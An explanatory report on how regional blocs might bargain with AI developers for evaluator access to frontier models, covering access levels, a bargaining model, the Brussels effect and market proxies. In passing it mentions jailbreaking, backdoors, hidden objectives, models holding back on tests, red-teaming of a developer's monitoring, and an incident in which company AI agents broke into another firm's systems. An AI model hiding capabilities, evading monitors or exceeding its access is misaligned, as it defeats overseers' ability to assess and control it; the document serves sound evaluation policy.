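# Can regional blocs bargain for access to frontier AI models for their evaluators?

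## What outside evaluators need from AI developers

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The best-known families are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, and nearly all the companies that build such models are American. Governments want to know whether a new model stays within the limits its developer sets and what it could help malicious users do, mainly in hacking and in making chemical and biological weapons. Several governments have set up bodies to test for this. How much these bodies learn depends on what the developer lets them see, so governments bargain for access, some alone and some through regional blocs such as the European Union.

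An outside evaluator is an organisation other than the developer that tests a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. Some are government bodies, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and others are private, such as METR and Apollo Research. Developers also test their own models and publish much of what they find, but they choose the tests and write up the results themselves.

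Evaluators need the developer's consent because a closed model runs on computers the developer controls. Customers send questions over the internet and get answers back, but they never hold the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. The developer therefore decides who may use a model before release, with which safeguards and for how long. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of third-party assessment, describes outside access as still dependent on developers' discretion and often limited to plain querying; the EU's AI Act, which gives regulators a right to request access, is a partial exception. Developers' discretion had led to uneven access by April 2026. UK AISI had tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills that Anthropic had kept off general sale, while Germany's cybersecurity agency had only held talks, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos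 is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

### Levels of access

Anyone with a credit card can test the public product, through a chat subscription or a paid interface (API) that lets software send thousands of questions. An evaluator can use this access to measure what ordinary users encounter and to try to trick the model into answering questions it would normally refuse (jailbreaking). But safeguards hide the upper limit of the model's abilities, and rate limits may leave too few runs for sound statistics, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out. Sometimes the answers also come from a different model than the one under test. Anthropic's launch notice for its June models, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), explains that queries to the public Fable 5 on some topics go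 to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happens in under 5 per cent of sessions on average, but an evaluator studying hacking or pathogens would be asking about those topics.

Early access moves the same testing to the weeks before release, when the developer can still fix a fault or hold the model back. Its value depends on how long evaluators have. Charnock and colleagues judge that evaluators with three weeks or less mostly find obvious weaknesses, since they have no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. For some risks, even a long period of access before release starts too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out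 that a model may do its worst damage inside the company, long before release.

Evaluators also need access to models with the safeguards off. Developers restrain a model mainly by training it to refuse and by using classifiers, separate programs that screen questions and answers. For an evaluator, they can switch off the classifiers or supply a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) explains why evaluators need results both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards estimate how much harm someone could do if they got around them or stole the model, while tests with safeguards estimate how well they hold. A model that refuses every dangerous request may be harmless, or it may be highly dangerous once its safeguards are removed. Publishing its weights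 would be reasonable only in the first case.

Testing without safeguards matters a great deal for measuring how well a model writes exploits. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, asks a model to turn 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI published results for leading closed American models, which they had run with system-level safeguards disabled to reduce refusals and measure full capability. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the most capable model achieved arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome, on an average of twenty tasks. An ordinary customer who gave Fable 5 the same tasks would probably have received refusals and attempts by Opus 4.8, and so recorded a lower score. Such a gap has been measured directly on Terminal-Bench,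 a benchmark whose tasks involve no hacking. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, are the same model under stricter and looser safeguards, and the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable lost 5.1 points on the benchmark to its cyber safeguards. The loss should be larger on tasks that the safeguards target.

Evaluators can learn more if they can also read a model's reasoning traces and fine-tune it. Many models work through a problem in text before they answer, and this trace helps an evaluator judge whether a model that fails a task is unable to do it or is declining or holding back. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the evaluator's own data, can bring out abilities that no question had elicited, and so gives a more reliable upper estimate of what the model can do. Charnock and colleagues group fine-tuning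 with access to log-probabilities, which give the probability a model assigns to each possible next word and let an evaluator estimate performance with fewer runs. None of this access shows the model's internal workings, and an evaluator may still miss a backdoor (a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off).

Evaluators who have a model's weights, or an interface that gives equivalent access, can read the model's internal states as it computes, search them for signs of deception, and alter them to see what happens. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried such methods on a closed model as of January 2026. Developers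 could allow them while keeping the weights on their own servers, by having evaluators work through a special interface or on the premises.

Even with a model's weights, an evaluator learns nothing about the company, such as how it monitors the AI agents it uses internally or what it permits them to do. Evaluators have to work inside the company to learn this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In November OpenAI announced that four private organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire), none of them a government evaluator, would work inside the company. They receive model checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training), source code and training data as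 each evaluation requires, according to an OpenAI blog post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Critics in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called this much narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September, because none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages.

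Charnock and colleagues sort model access into three levels. Access Level 1 lets evaluators query the model before release for at least 20 business days, with the option of switching the classifiers off and reading the reasoning traces. Level 2 adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and a detailed account of the developer's own tests, and Level 3 adds access to the model's internals. They read the EU code as requiring at least Level 1, which is already well beyond what an ordinary customer can buy.

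It is less clear whether an evaluator always needs the deepest level of access. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how far into a model they could look, how many queries they could make and how large the auditing networks were. For measuring bias between two groups, queries and network size mattered more than inside access. For catching a developer who substitutes false evidence, inside access was decisive. For spotting lies by four open-weight language models, the first step into the internal layers mattered most. Goyal and colleagues conclude that an auditor who is short of one resource can sometimes make do with more of another, which leaves room to negotiate. Charnock and colleagues doubt that one aspect of access can generally replace another. For example, full information about the training data will not make a backdoor easy to find from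 outside. The answer probably varies with the task. But none of the three experiments tested a dangerous capability, and two of them used small classifiers built for the purpose, so a government that hopes to accept shallower access in return for more queries in a hacking or biology evaluation has little evidence to go on.

### What access costs a developer, and what it brings

Giving outside evaluators access takes staff time, because a developer's employees have to negotiate terms, set up a secure environment, supervise the evaluators and answer their questions. Charnock and colleagues note that a company may have few people with experience of this work, and that those people may have no time for it.

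Leaks are the more serious worry, and the risk grows with deeper access. An evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and architecture from log-probabilities. Notes on how to get past the classifiers would be valuable to attackers. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out an attack. Evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think that precautions used in other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and on-site document rooms, can probably contain these risks, and that companies could offer Level 2 today. The companies seem more worried. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that as late as 5 October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, because they feared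 losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve the full text of reports.

Delay is also a problem. Twenty business days is a long time for a company racing its competitors, and the model may change so much in that time that the results apply to a version nobody will use.

A developer that deals with governments also has reason to consider precedent, which Charnock and colleagues do not list among the drawbacks of giving access. Once it has given one state's institute a model with the safeguards off, it has to explain to the next state why it refuses. Each additional approval means another team to vet and another place from which secrets could leak. If developers think this way, a small state's request looks like a bigger burden to them than the evaluation itself would be.

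Developers also get something in return for access: expert testing that they don't pay for, at least where a government employs the testers. OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their classifiers, along with details of how the safeguards work, so that the two institutes could find weaknesses. How much a developer gains depends on the evaluator's skill. The Decoder attributes Britain's head start over the EU largely to technical staff. If that is right, it suggests that market size is not the only thing that helps a government get access.

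Outside testing also makes a developer's safety claims more credible, provided the public believes the tester is free to disagree. More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and take no reward that depends on their findings. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessing teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. Evaluators also face subtler pressures. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. According to Reuters, they told readers that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in future had influenced how they drafted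 and redacted the report.

The remaining gain for developers is goodwill with regulators, which they have so far sought first from Washington. OpenAI tied its November assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI executives had signed with President Trump in September, as ITPro reported. A foreign government has to give developers a reason to want its goodwill too.

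### What needs no permission

An evaluator without an agreement can still buy ordinary access where the developer sells it, although sales can stop suddenly, as they did for two Anthropic models under a US export directive in June 2026. It can also test open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. With enough computing power, it can use the whole range of methods on these models, including fine-tuning and removing safeguards. Some of them need a lot of computing power. Kimi K3, for example, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

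Open-weight models can stand in for closed ones only to the extent that they keep up with them. In the July assessment that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, UK AISI and CAISI compared the open-weight Kimi K3 with the leading closed models. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. The institutes also tested the models on a simulated corporate network, where a complete intrusion involves 32 steps and would take a human expert about twenty hours.

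| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | about 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete intrusions in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Woodward and Rogoyski call the gap real but narrowing. The figures measure it in scores rather than months, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score rests on a single benchmark with a wide margin of error. The two institutes also ran the closed models with safeguards disabled, which an ordinary customer cannot do. An evaluator without that access could establish what Kimi K3 can do, but would have to rely on others' results to judge how far it trails the closed models.

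Published evaluations are the other free resource. Anthropic issues a long report of its tests with each major model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states, for example, that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. That is useful to a health ministry anywhere, though much depends on what the developer chooses to report. Bowen and colleagues surveyed disclosures on the models of 2024 and found that companies rarely tested both with and without safeguards and used terms such as "low-refusal" without defining them. More recent reports are fuller but still leave room for dispute. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, on the November 2026 models, the commentator thezvi complains that Anthropic does not make clear what result would have crossed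 its next biological threshold. He also rejects Anthropic's conclusion about automated AI research. His objection carries some weight because METR, which had access, had just estimated that AI was speeding up such research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

A government that relies on such reports cannot rerun the tests or add its own. It needs privileged access to learn how a model handles requests in Vietnamese or Swahili with the safeguards off, or what the model could do to the software that runs the country's power grid. A small state has little to offer a developer in return for that access. Can a group of states obtain it when a small member could not, and if so, is that because of the size of their common market?

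## How pooled demand changes a bargain, and where the Brussels effect applies

A developer that receives a request for access has to weigh what it would give up by agreeing against what the government might do if it refuses. In its simplest form, the bargain comes down to one inequality. The developer grants access if

*pV + S > C*

V is the revenue that the government could cut off by restricting the developer's products, and p is the chance that it would do so after a refusal. Multiplying them gives the loss the developer expects from refusing, which is the government's market leverage. S is the value of the evaluator's work to the developer, for example as free expert testing. C is the full burden of granting access, including staff time, delay, the risk of leaks and the precedent for the next government that asks. The developer's home government may forbid the deal regardless of these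 values, and the US export directive of June 2026 showed that this risk is real.

A small state is weak on p as well as V. If it blocks a popular AI product, its own companies, universities and ministries lose a tool they use every day, and the developer knows this. Whether the developer believes its threat to block the product depends on the state's outside option, meaning what it has left if the talks fail. A country that could move its users to a rival developer or an open-weight model has a better outside option than one whose software already depends on a single supplier.

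### A bloc of ten invented states

Suppose that ten states each buy $20m of a developer's products a year, that giving an evaluator access costs the developer $50m, and that the developer gains nothing from the evaluator's work (S = 0). These numbers are invented. If a state negotiates alone and the developer sees an even chance that it would act on its threat, the developer expects to lose $10m by refusing access, so it refuses. If the ten states act as one, with the same even chance, the developer expects to lose $100m by refusing, so it grants access.

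The ten states threaten $100m in total whether they negotiate separately or as a bloc. Separately, they make ten requests that would together cost the developer $500m, each backed by a threat of only $10m. The bloc makes one request backed by the whole $100m.

The gain therefore depends on the members making a single request. One regional evaluator needs one contract and one secure environment, and the developer has one team to vet. If every member sends its own staff and runs its own tests, the cost rises again. In this example, the bloc's bargain fails once each of the nine further members adds about $5.6m to the original $50m.

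The bloc must also be able to act as one. Suppose instead that the cut-off takes effect only if all ten governments carry it out, and that each decides independently. The chance of a full cut-off is then the product of the ten individual chances. If each government is 90 per cent likely to carry it out, that chance is about 35 per cent, and at 80 per cent it is about 11 per cent.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Chance of cut-off | Revenue at stake | Expected loss | Access at C = $50m? |
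|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state alone | 50% | $20m | $10m | No |
| Ten states acting as one | 50% | $200m | $100m | Yes |
| All ten must act, each 90% reliable | 35% | $200m | about $70m | Yes |
| All ten must act, each 80% reliable | 11% | $200m | about $21m | No |
| Seven votes bind all ten, each 80% reliable | 88% | $200m | about $176m | Yes |

If each government is only 80 per cent reliable, no bloc of this kind is large enough. The expected loss peaks at about $33m with four or five members, because each further member reduces the chance of joint action proportionally more than it increases the revenue at stake. Changing the decision rule raises the expected loss far more than adding members does. If seven votes are enough to commit all ten states, the expected loss is about $176m, even though the governments are no more reliable.

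Multiplying the chances probably makes unanimity look less likely than it is, because governments that watch one another tend to act together or give way together. But the problem is real, and it also affects the European Union. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) notes that EU food safety standards have not spread abroad, partly because the rules differ between member states and so cover a smaller market than the EU as a whole.

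### Separate deals with members

A developer facing a bloc can also negotiate with its members one by one. Suppose it can satisfy one member with cheap licences for schools or a training programme for civil servants, at a cost of $3m. If the bloc needs unanimity, that single deal ends the threat. If the remaining members can still act together, each departure reduces the threat by only $10m, so the developer has to win over five of the ten members to bring it down to $50m. That would cost $15m, still much less than granting access.

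Members have good reason to accept a separate deal. If a state expects the bloc to succeed without it, it can take the deal and still read whatever the regional evaluator publishes. If it expects the bloc to fail, the deal may be all it can get. A separate deal is also politically attractive because a minister can announce it within months. ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, cites Hilda Barasa of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, who says that coordination between African governments is very costly and "there's always the incentive for countries to negotiate bilaterally".

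A bloc can make defection less attractive. Its members could agree that any terms one of them receives must go to all, which would raise the cost of the $3m offer to $30m. That would still cost the developer less than granting access, but every member would gain something. Members could also share unpublished findings only with states that stay in. The most reliable remedy is to give a common authority the power to negotiate and punish, so that no member has a threat of its own to give up in exchange for a separate deal. Few regional organisations have such an authority.

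A bloc can make promises as well as threats. ICTworks suggests that twenty countries could commit a combined procurement budget over five years, write common audit requirements into every AI contract, or threaten to standardise on Mistral or DeepSeek in their public health systems. A promised purchase counts on the left side of the inequality, as a threatened loss does, but it doesn't take a product away from the bloc's own citizens, so governments may find it easier to keep a promise to buy than to carry out a threat to ban. The promise has to be for business the developer wouldn't have won anyway.

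### Why larger buyers do not always bargain better

The inequality shows only whether a deal is possible, not how the two sides would divide the gain. John Nash gave the standard answer to the second question in his 1950 paper *The Bargaining Problem*. Under a few conditions of fairness and consistency, the two sides settle on the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over their outside options. If they are dividing a sum of money, each gets the value of its outside option plus half of whatever the agreement adds. An evaluator's gain might be deeper or earlier access rather than money. The larger party does not automatically get a larger share, because size matters in Nash's solution only if it changes the outside options or the amount to divide.

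Economists have studied how pooled demand changes a bargain in cable television, where channels sell their programmes to distributors of very different sizes. *The Role Of Firm Size In Bilateral Bargaining* (Chipty and Snyder, 1999) shows that a merger between buyers strengthens their position if the supplier's surplus function is concave and weakens it if the function is convex. This function gives the supplier's total gain for each amount of business it does. When it is concave, each additional customer adds less than the one before, so losing many customers hurts the supplier proportionally more than losing one. The reverse is true when it is convex.

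An AI developer could lose more or less when all ten invented states leave together than the sum of what it would lose from each leaving alone. If it is short of computing capacity, it might lose only $5m when one state leaves, because it can sell that capacity to someone else. If all ten leave, it might have to cut prices to find enough new buyers and lose $150m, three times the sum of ten single losses. Pooling then gives the states leverage they did not have separately. The result is different if the states use the product to build software for one another, so that each market makes the others more valuable. One departure might then cost the developer $30m and all ten $200m, which is less than the $300m total of ten separate threats. The bloc would still have the advantage of making only one request.

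The evidence on actual bargaining is mixed. In laboratory experiments by Normann, Ruffle and Snyder (2006), large buyers bargaining with a seller got discounts only when the seller's cost of supplying each additional unit rose, which makes the surplus function concave. *Do buyer-size discounts depend on the curvature of the surplus function?* (2021), a later version of the same study, cites field research that found large-buyer discounts where suppliers competed but not under monopoly. *Size Effects and Bargaining Power in the Multichannel Television Industry* (Doudchenko and Yurukoglu, 2016) estimates that large American television distributors such as Comcast pay about 25 per cent less for content than smaller ones.

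In Inderst and Montez's theoretical model, size can also be a weakness. A large buyer pays more per unit than a small one if buyers have little bargaining power to begin with, because size makes each side more dependent on the other. A bloc that cuts off a developer has to find replacements for all its members at once, which is harder than finding them for one small country.

These studies concern prices for ordinary goods, and access to a frontier model is different. Several developers compete for a bloc's customers, so the bloc can credibly threaten to move its spending. But only Anthropic can give an evaluator access to Claude, and testing a rival's model reveals little about Claude. If a developer refuses access and the bloc moves its spending to a rival, the evaluator still can't test the model it wanted to test.

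### Bradford's conditions and evaluator access

The EU has often changed how companies behave abroad without bargaining over it. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) gave this influence its name. A company that wants to sell in Europe has to follow European rules, and it follows them everywhere if running two versions of its product is too expensive. This is the de facto Brussels effect. In the de jure version, other governments copy the EU's laws. Columbia Law School's notice about the article, also titled *The Brussels Effect*, contrasts the market mechanism with coercion, in which a state spreads its rules by threatening or imposing sanctions. A bloc that threatens a developer's sales to get access for its evaluators is closer to coercion. The Brussels effect would apply if developers then gave other governments the same access unprompted.

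Bradford sets five conditions for the effect: a large market, the regulatory capacity to use it, a willingness to make strict rules, targets that cannot easily move away (inelastic targets), and a product or practice that the company cannot cheaply split between markets (non-divisibility). Siegmann and Anderljung were the first to apply these ideas fully to AI. Writing in 2022 about the European Commission's draft of the AI Act, they broke several of the conditions into smaller parts.

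They separate two effects of market size. The absolute size of the EU market determines whether a company stays when the rules tighten. The EU's share of the world market, which they put at no less than 15 per cent, determines whether the company sells the European version elsewhere. Absolute size matters more in bargaining for access, because it determines V. But V can be close to zero for the model an evaluator most wants to see. If a developer keeps a model off general sale, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, a bloc has few sales of that model to cut off and must threaten to restrict sales of the developer's other products instead.

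*Regulatory capacity* affects every other term in the inequality. Skilled evaluators find faults that the developer wants to know about, which raises S. Secure facilities lower C. A record of punishing companies raises p, but Europe's record under its data protection law, the GDPR, is uneven. Siegmann and Anderljung count 990 fines and other penalties by the end of 2021, including a €746m fine that Luxembourg's regulator imposed on Amazon. They also cite the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which found that 98 per cent of the major cases referred to Ireland, where several large technology companies have their European headquarters, remained unresolved. A developer might conclude that European penalties are large but slow. Even so, the power to fine is useful in a bargain because a fine makes refusal expensive without depriving Europeans of the product, so a regulator can threaten one more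 credibly than a ban.

The EU clearly meets the condition of *strict rules*. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the EU and nineteen countries that have no frontier developer of their own. None of the nineteen countries legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated. Most of the evaluation bodies they found cannot act on their own results. A bloc without such a law has to bargain for access that the EU can at least claim as a legal obligation.

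The condition of *inelastic targets* depends on the difference between consumers and capital. Investors can move money out of a strictly regulated market, but a company that wants European customers has to sell to them in Europe. This is largely true of AI sales, although Siegmann and Anderljung expect some suppliers to launch products later in Europe than elsewhere. The things an evaluator wants to examine are more like capital, because an American developer can keep its model weights, the engineers who understand them and its internal records in the United States while still selling in Europe.

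### Why access need not spread

Access most clearly fails the condition of *non-divisibility*. A developer can admit one evaluator and refuse the next without making a second version of the model, and refusing costs nothing.

Siegmann and Anderljung recast non-divisibility as a comparison of costs, which makes the problem easy to see. A company that already sells an EU-compliant product will also sell it elsewhere if

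*R₁ − K₁ > R₂ − K₂ − F − D*

The left side is the profit outside the EU from the compliant product, which is revenue R₁ minus the running cost of compliance there, K₁. On the right, R₂ and K₂ are the same quantities for a non-compliant version, F is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules separately, and D is the cost of maintaining two versions. When D is high, for example because a company would have to change a product early in its development and then maintain two lines, the company sells the European version outside the EU too.

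For evaluator access, D is about zero. F and K₂ are also zero wherever local law doesn't require access. Customers in Ghana are unlikely to buy more of a product because Ghana's government has tested it, so R₁ and R₂ are roughly equal. The inequality then reduces to −K₁ > 0, which is false whenever another evaluator costs the developer anything, so the second government has to win access with its own leverage or the value of its own work, as the first did.

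The EU might still make it cheaper for developers to grant access to those who ask later. Once a developer has built a secure interface and trained staff to supervise outsiders, it can use both again. If this cut the cost in the invented example from $50m to $9m, a single state's $10m threat would succeed. But a developer worried about leaks and precedent may resist the second request more than the first.

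Safety practices are harder to confine to one market than access is. Schwab and colleagues summarise two opposing views of how much harder. Christoph (2026) argues that companies can limit compliance to Europe much more easily under AI rules than under the GDPR. Companies rebuilt their data systems for the GDPR and had no reason to run a weaker system alongside the new one, whereas an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full European paperwork only in Europe. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because the rules may eventually require changes to the model itself. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the EU's code of practice becomes the worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it, because its safety measures apply to the model rather than to the product built on it, and customising a model for each market would be expensive.

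Each argument fits some measures better than others. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, or testing it before release, happens once and affects users everywhere. Classifiers are easier to vary from place to place. Anthropic already varies safeguards by customer, as with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and could presumably vary them by country. Iradukunda's argument also covers only companies that sign the code of practice. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains that providers that decline to sign are still bound by the AI Act but may show their compliance in another way.

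### The wider debate about AI and the Brussels effect

Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively expected both versions of the effect for parts of the AI Act. They thought companies would be most likely to follow the European rules worldwide for products such as medical devices and software for managing workers, and less likely to for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. For the large general models that evaluators test today, they wrote only that an effect was possible. The Commission's draft had no separate rules for such models, so the forecast offers little evidence about evaluator access.

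Other scholars expected a smaller effect. In *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, a 2022 Brookings article that Siegmann and Anderljung cite, Engler predicted worldwide consequences but a limited Brussels effect. He thought some companies could avoid the rules or separate their European business more easily than others. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, questions the comparison with data protection itself. Crum argues that privacy law dealt with familiar harms, whereas regulators face basic uncertainty about AI and the AI Act leaves much open. He expects governments to try different approaches and borrow what works, with the EU learning from others as much as teaching them. For evaluators, this would mean institutes exchanging methods and results, which requires less power over developers than winning access does.

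Developments since then mostly favour the critics on the de jure effect. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found only Canada and Brazil drafting frameworks similar to the AI Act, and identified Peru as having passed laws that echo it. In the mapping by Schwab and colleagues, sixteen of twenty jurisdictions address at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 per cent of the provisions recorded are in binding law. Other governments have taken up the same subjects as the EU without putting comparable duties on developers.

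Politics has also become less favourable. Crum describes a US government that closely identifies with the interests of American technology companies and objects when the EU enforces its digital rules. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* asks whether influence now runs the other way, with American deregulation encouraging Europe to delay its own law. Anton Leicht, as reported by Schwab and colleagues, argues that rules of this kind once spread because few people in Washington paid attention to them, and that this is no longer true of AI. In the bargaining model, such pressure lowers p, since a bloc that fears American retaliation is less likely to carry out its threat, however large its market.

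Defenders of the AI Act reply that it can influence the world without other countries copying it. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* points to the Act's duties to evaluate the most capable models, document the results and report serious incidents. Because the results are documented, regulators elsewhere can use evidence that developers had to produce for Europe. If European evaluators find a way around a model's safeguards and the developer fixes the model itself, users in every country benefit because they all use the same model. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* objects that influence is not the same as impact, and that rules have to protect people as well as spread. It is too early to settle the argument by counting cases. Slaughter and May's *EU AI Act provider briefing* (2026), written for companies in September, still treats whether a Brussels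 effect exists as a question, and reports that many of the issues that matter most to providers remain unclear.

How much other governments gain depends on what the EU publishes. Detailed findings about a dangerous capability are often too sensitive to release, and a developer may insist on confidentiality before it gives an evaluator access. But the more other governments can learn from European reports, the less reason they have to risk a confrontation with a developer over their own access, which makes a second bloc harder to hold together.

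## What the European, Southeast Asian and African markets are worth to developers

V, the revenue that a government could cut off, is hard to estimate because AI developers publish little about where their customers are. The fullest disclosure so far is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026 and revised it a week later.

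### What Anthropic earns, and from whom

Anthropic's revenue was $4.59bn in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it was $16.29bn, fourteen times as much as a year earlier, Financial Express reported from the company's filing. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96bn, bringing the nine-month total to $33.24bn, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

The United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which drew on a confidential draft of the filing. Customers in all other countries therefore paid about $1.6bn, which Reuters does not break down. Anthropic has described Europe as its fastest-growing region by revenue, but it gave no amounts when it announced its Paris and Munich offices, as Tech.eu's *Anthropic to open offices in Paris and Munich* (2025)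 noted. Anthropic said its annualised revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year, according to CNA's *AI startup Anthropic expands in Europe with offices in Paris, Munich*. Because that figure combines the three regions, outsiders cannot tell what African customers contribute.

Less is known about OpenAI. Its audited accounts for 2025 reached the public through a journalist, and *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, gives the revenue for the whole company as $13.07bn. Google's owner, Alphabet, reports revenue by region. Its 2024 accounts attribute 29 per cent, about $100bn, to Europe, the Middle East and Africa, most of it from advertising. A bloc willing to restrict a developer's other products would therefore have far more leverage over Google than over Anthropic, which sells little besides Claude.

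Anthropic's revenue is also concentrated in a small number of customers. The five largest accounted for about 25 per cent over the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8.3bn, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). The article adds that Anthropic did not name them and that many customers could stop spending at any time. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports in its profile *Anthropic* that some 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September produced 74 per cent of revenue, and about 40 million smaller ones produced the rest. On average, a large customer paid $2.2m and a small one about $230, so it would take some 9,500 small customers to replace the revenue from one large one.

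A country can have many users and still bring a developer little revenue. In September 2025 nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025), yet those countries supplied only about a third of the year's revenue. Storyboard18's *Anthropic plans to hire in India as Claude AI demand surges* (2025) reported that India was the second-largest market by use, with 7.2 per cent of the world total. A year later Anthropic's prospectus contained no specific information about Indian customers, according to IANS. From November 2025 OpenAI gave away a year of its cheapest paid plan in India, which added users without adding subscription income.

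### Three blocs compared

The table compares the three blocs by proxies because revenue figures by region are unavailable. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has eleven members and the African Union has 55. The table uses rounded GDP figures from the World Bank, population figures from the United Nations and electricity data from the International Energy Agency (IEA). Use per head comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, which gives each country's share of Claude use relative to its population. A score of 1 means that a country uses Claude as much as its population would predict. The Business Times' *Anthropic to open Singapore office in October* gives the newest score for Singapore, and tportal's *Anthropic širi poslovanje u Europi, otvara dva nova ureda* gives the ranking of Germany and France. Africa's share of data-centre capacity comes from iAfrica.

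| Proxy | European Union | ASEAN | African Union | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | about $19tn | about $4tn | about $2.8tn | 2024, World Bank |
| Population | 450m | 690m | 1.5bn | 2024, United Nations |
| Paying users of Claude | not published | not published | not published | – |
| Claude use per head | Germany and France in the world's top 20 | Singapore 5.81; Indonesia 0.36 | Nigeria 0.20 | EU: Nov 2025, tportal; Singapore: Sept 2026, The Business Times; others: Sept 2025, Anthropic Economic Index |
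| Data centres | about 15% of world electricity use by data centres (all Europe) | no comparable figure | under 1% of world capacity | EU: 2024, IEA; Africa: 2026, iAfrica |
| Anthropic offices | Dublin, Paris, Munich, Milan | Singapore | none | 2025–26, Tech.eu, Anthropic, The Business Times, IANS |

GDP is probably the best of these proxies, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, and richer economies have more businesses that can afford its models. But GDP doesn't reflect what those businesses do. Programmers were early and heavy users of Claude, so a country with a large software industry will spend more on AI relative to its GDP, and one that depends on oil or farming will spend less. Population is a poor guide to present revenue, since Africa has more than three times the EU's population but about a seventh of its GDP.

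Use per head shows where people have taken up Claude, but a small country with a high score accounts for little of total use. Singapore ranks second of 121 countries, but its six million people account for only around half a per cent of worldwide use. The index also hides differences within a bloc. For example, Indonesia has more than forty times Singapore's population and uses Claude far less per head. The index also does not distinguish free users from businesses that pay for every query.

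Data-centre capacity is a better guide to how much demand firms expect than to where their customers are, since a company in Nairobi can buy Claude from servers in Europe. The African evidence on expected demand is discouraging. The continent's five largest markets together had less capacity than France in 2024, according to iAfrica, and a $1bn data centre that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned in Kenya stalled when the government would not commit to the purchases they wanted.

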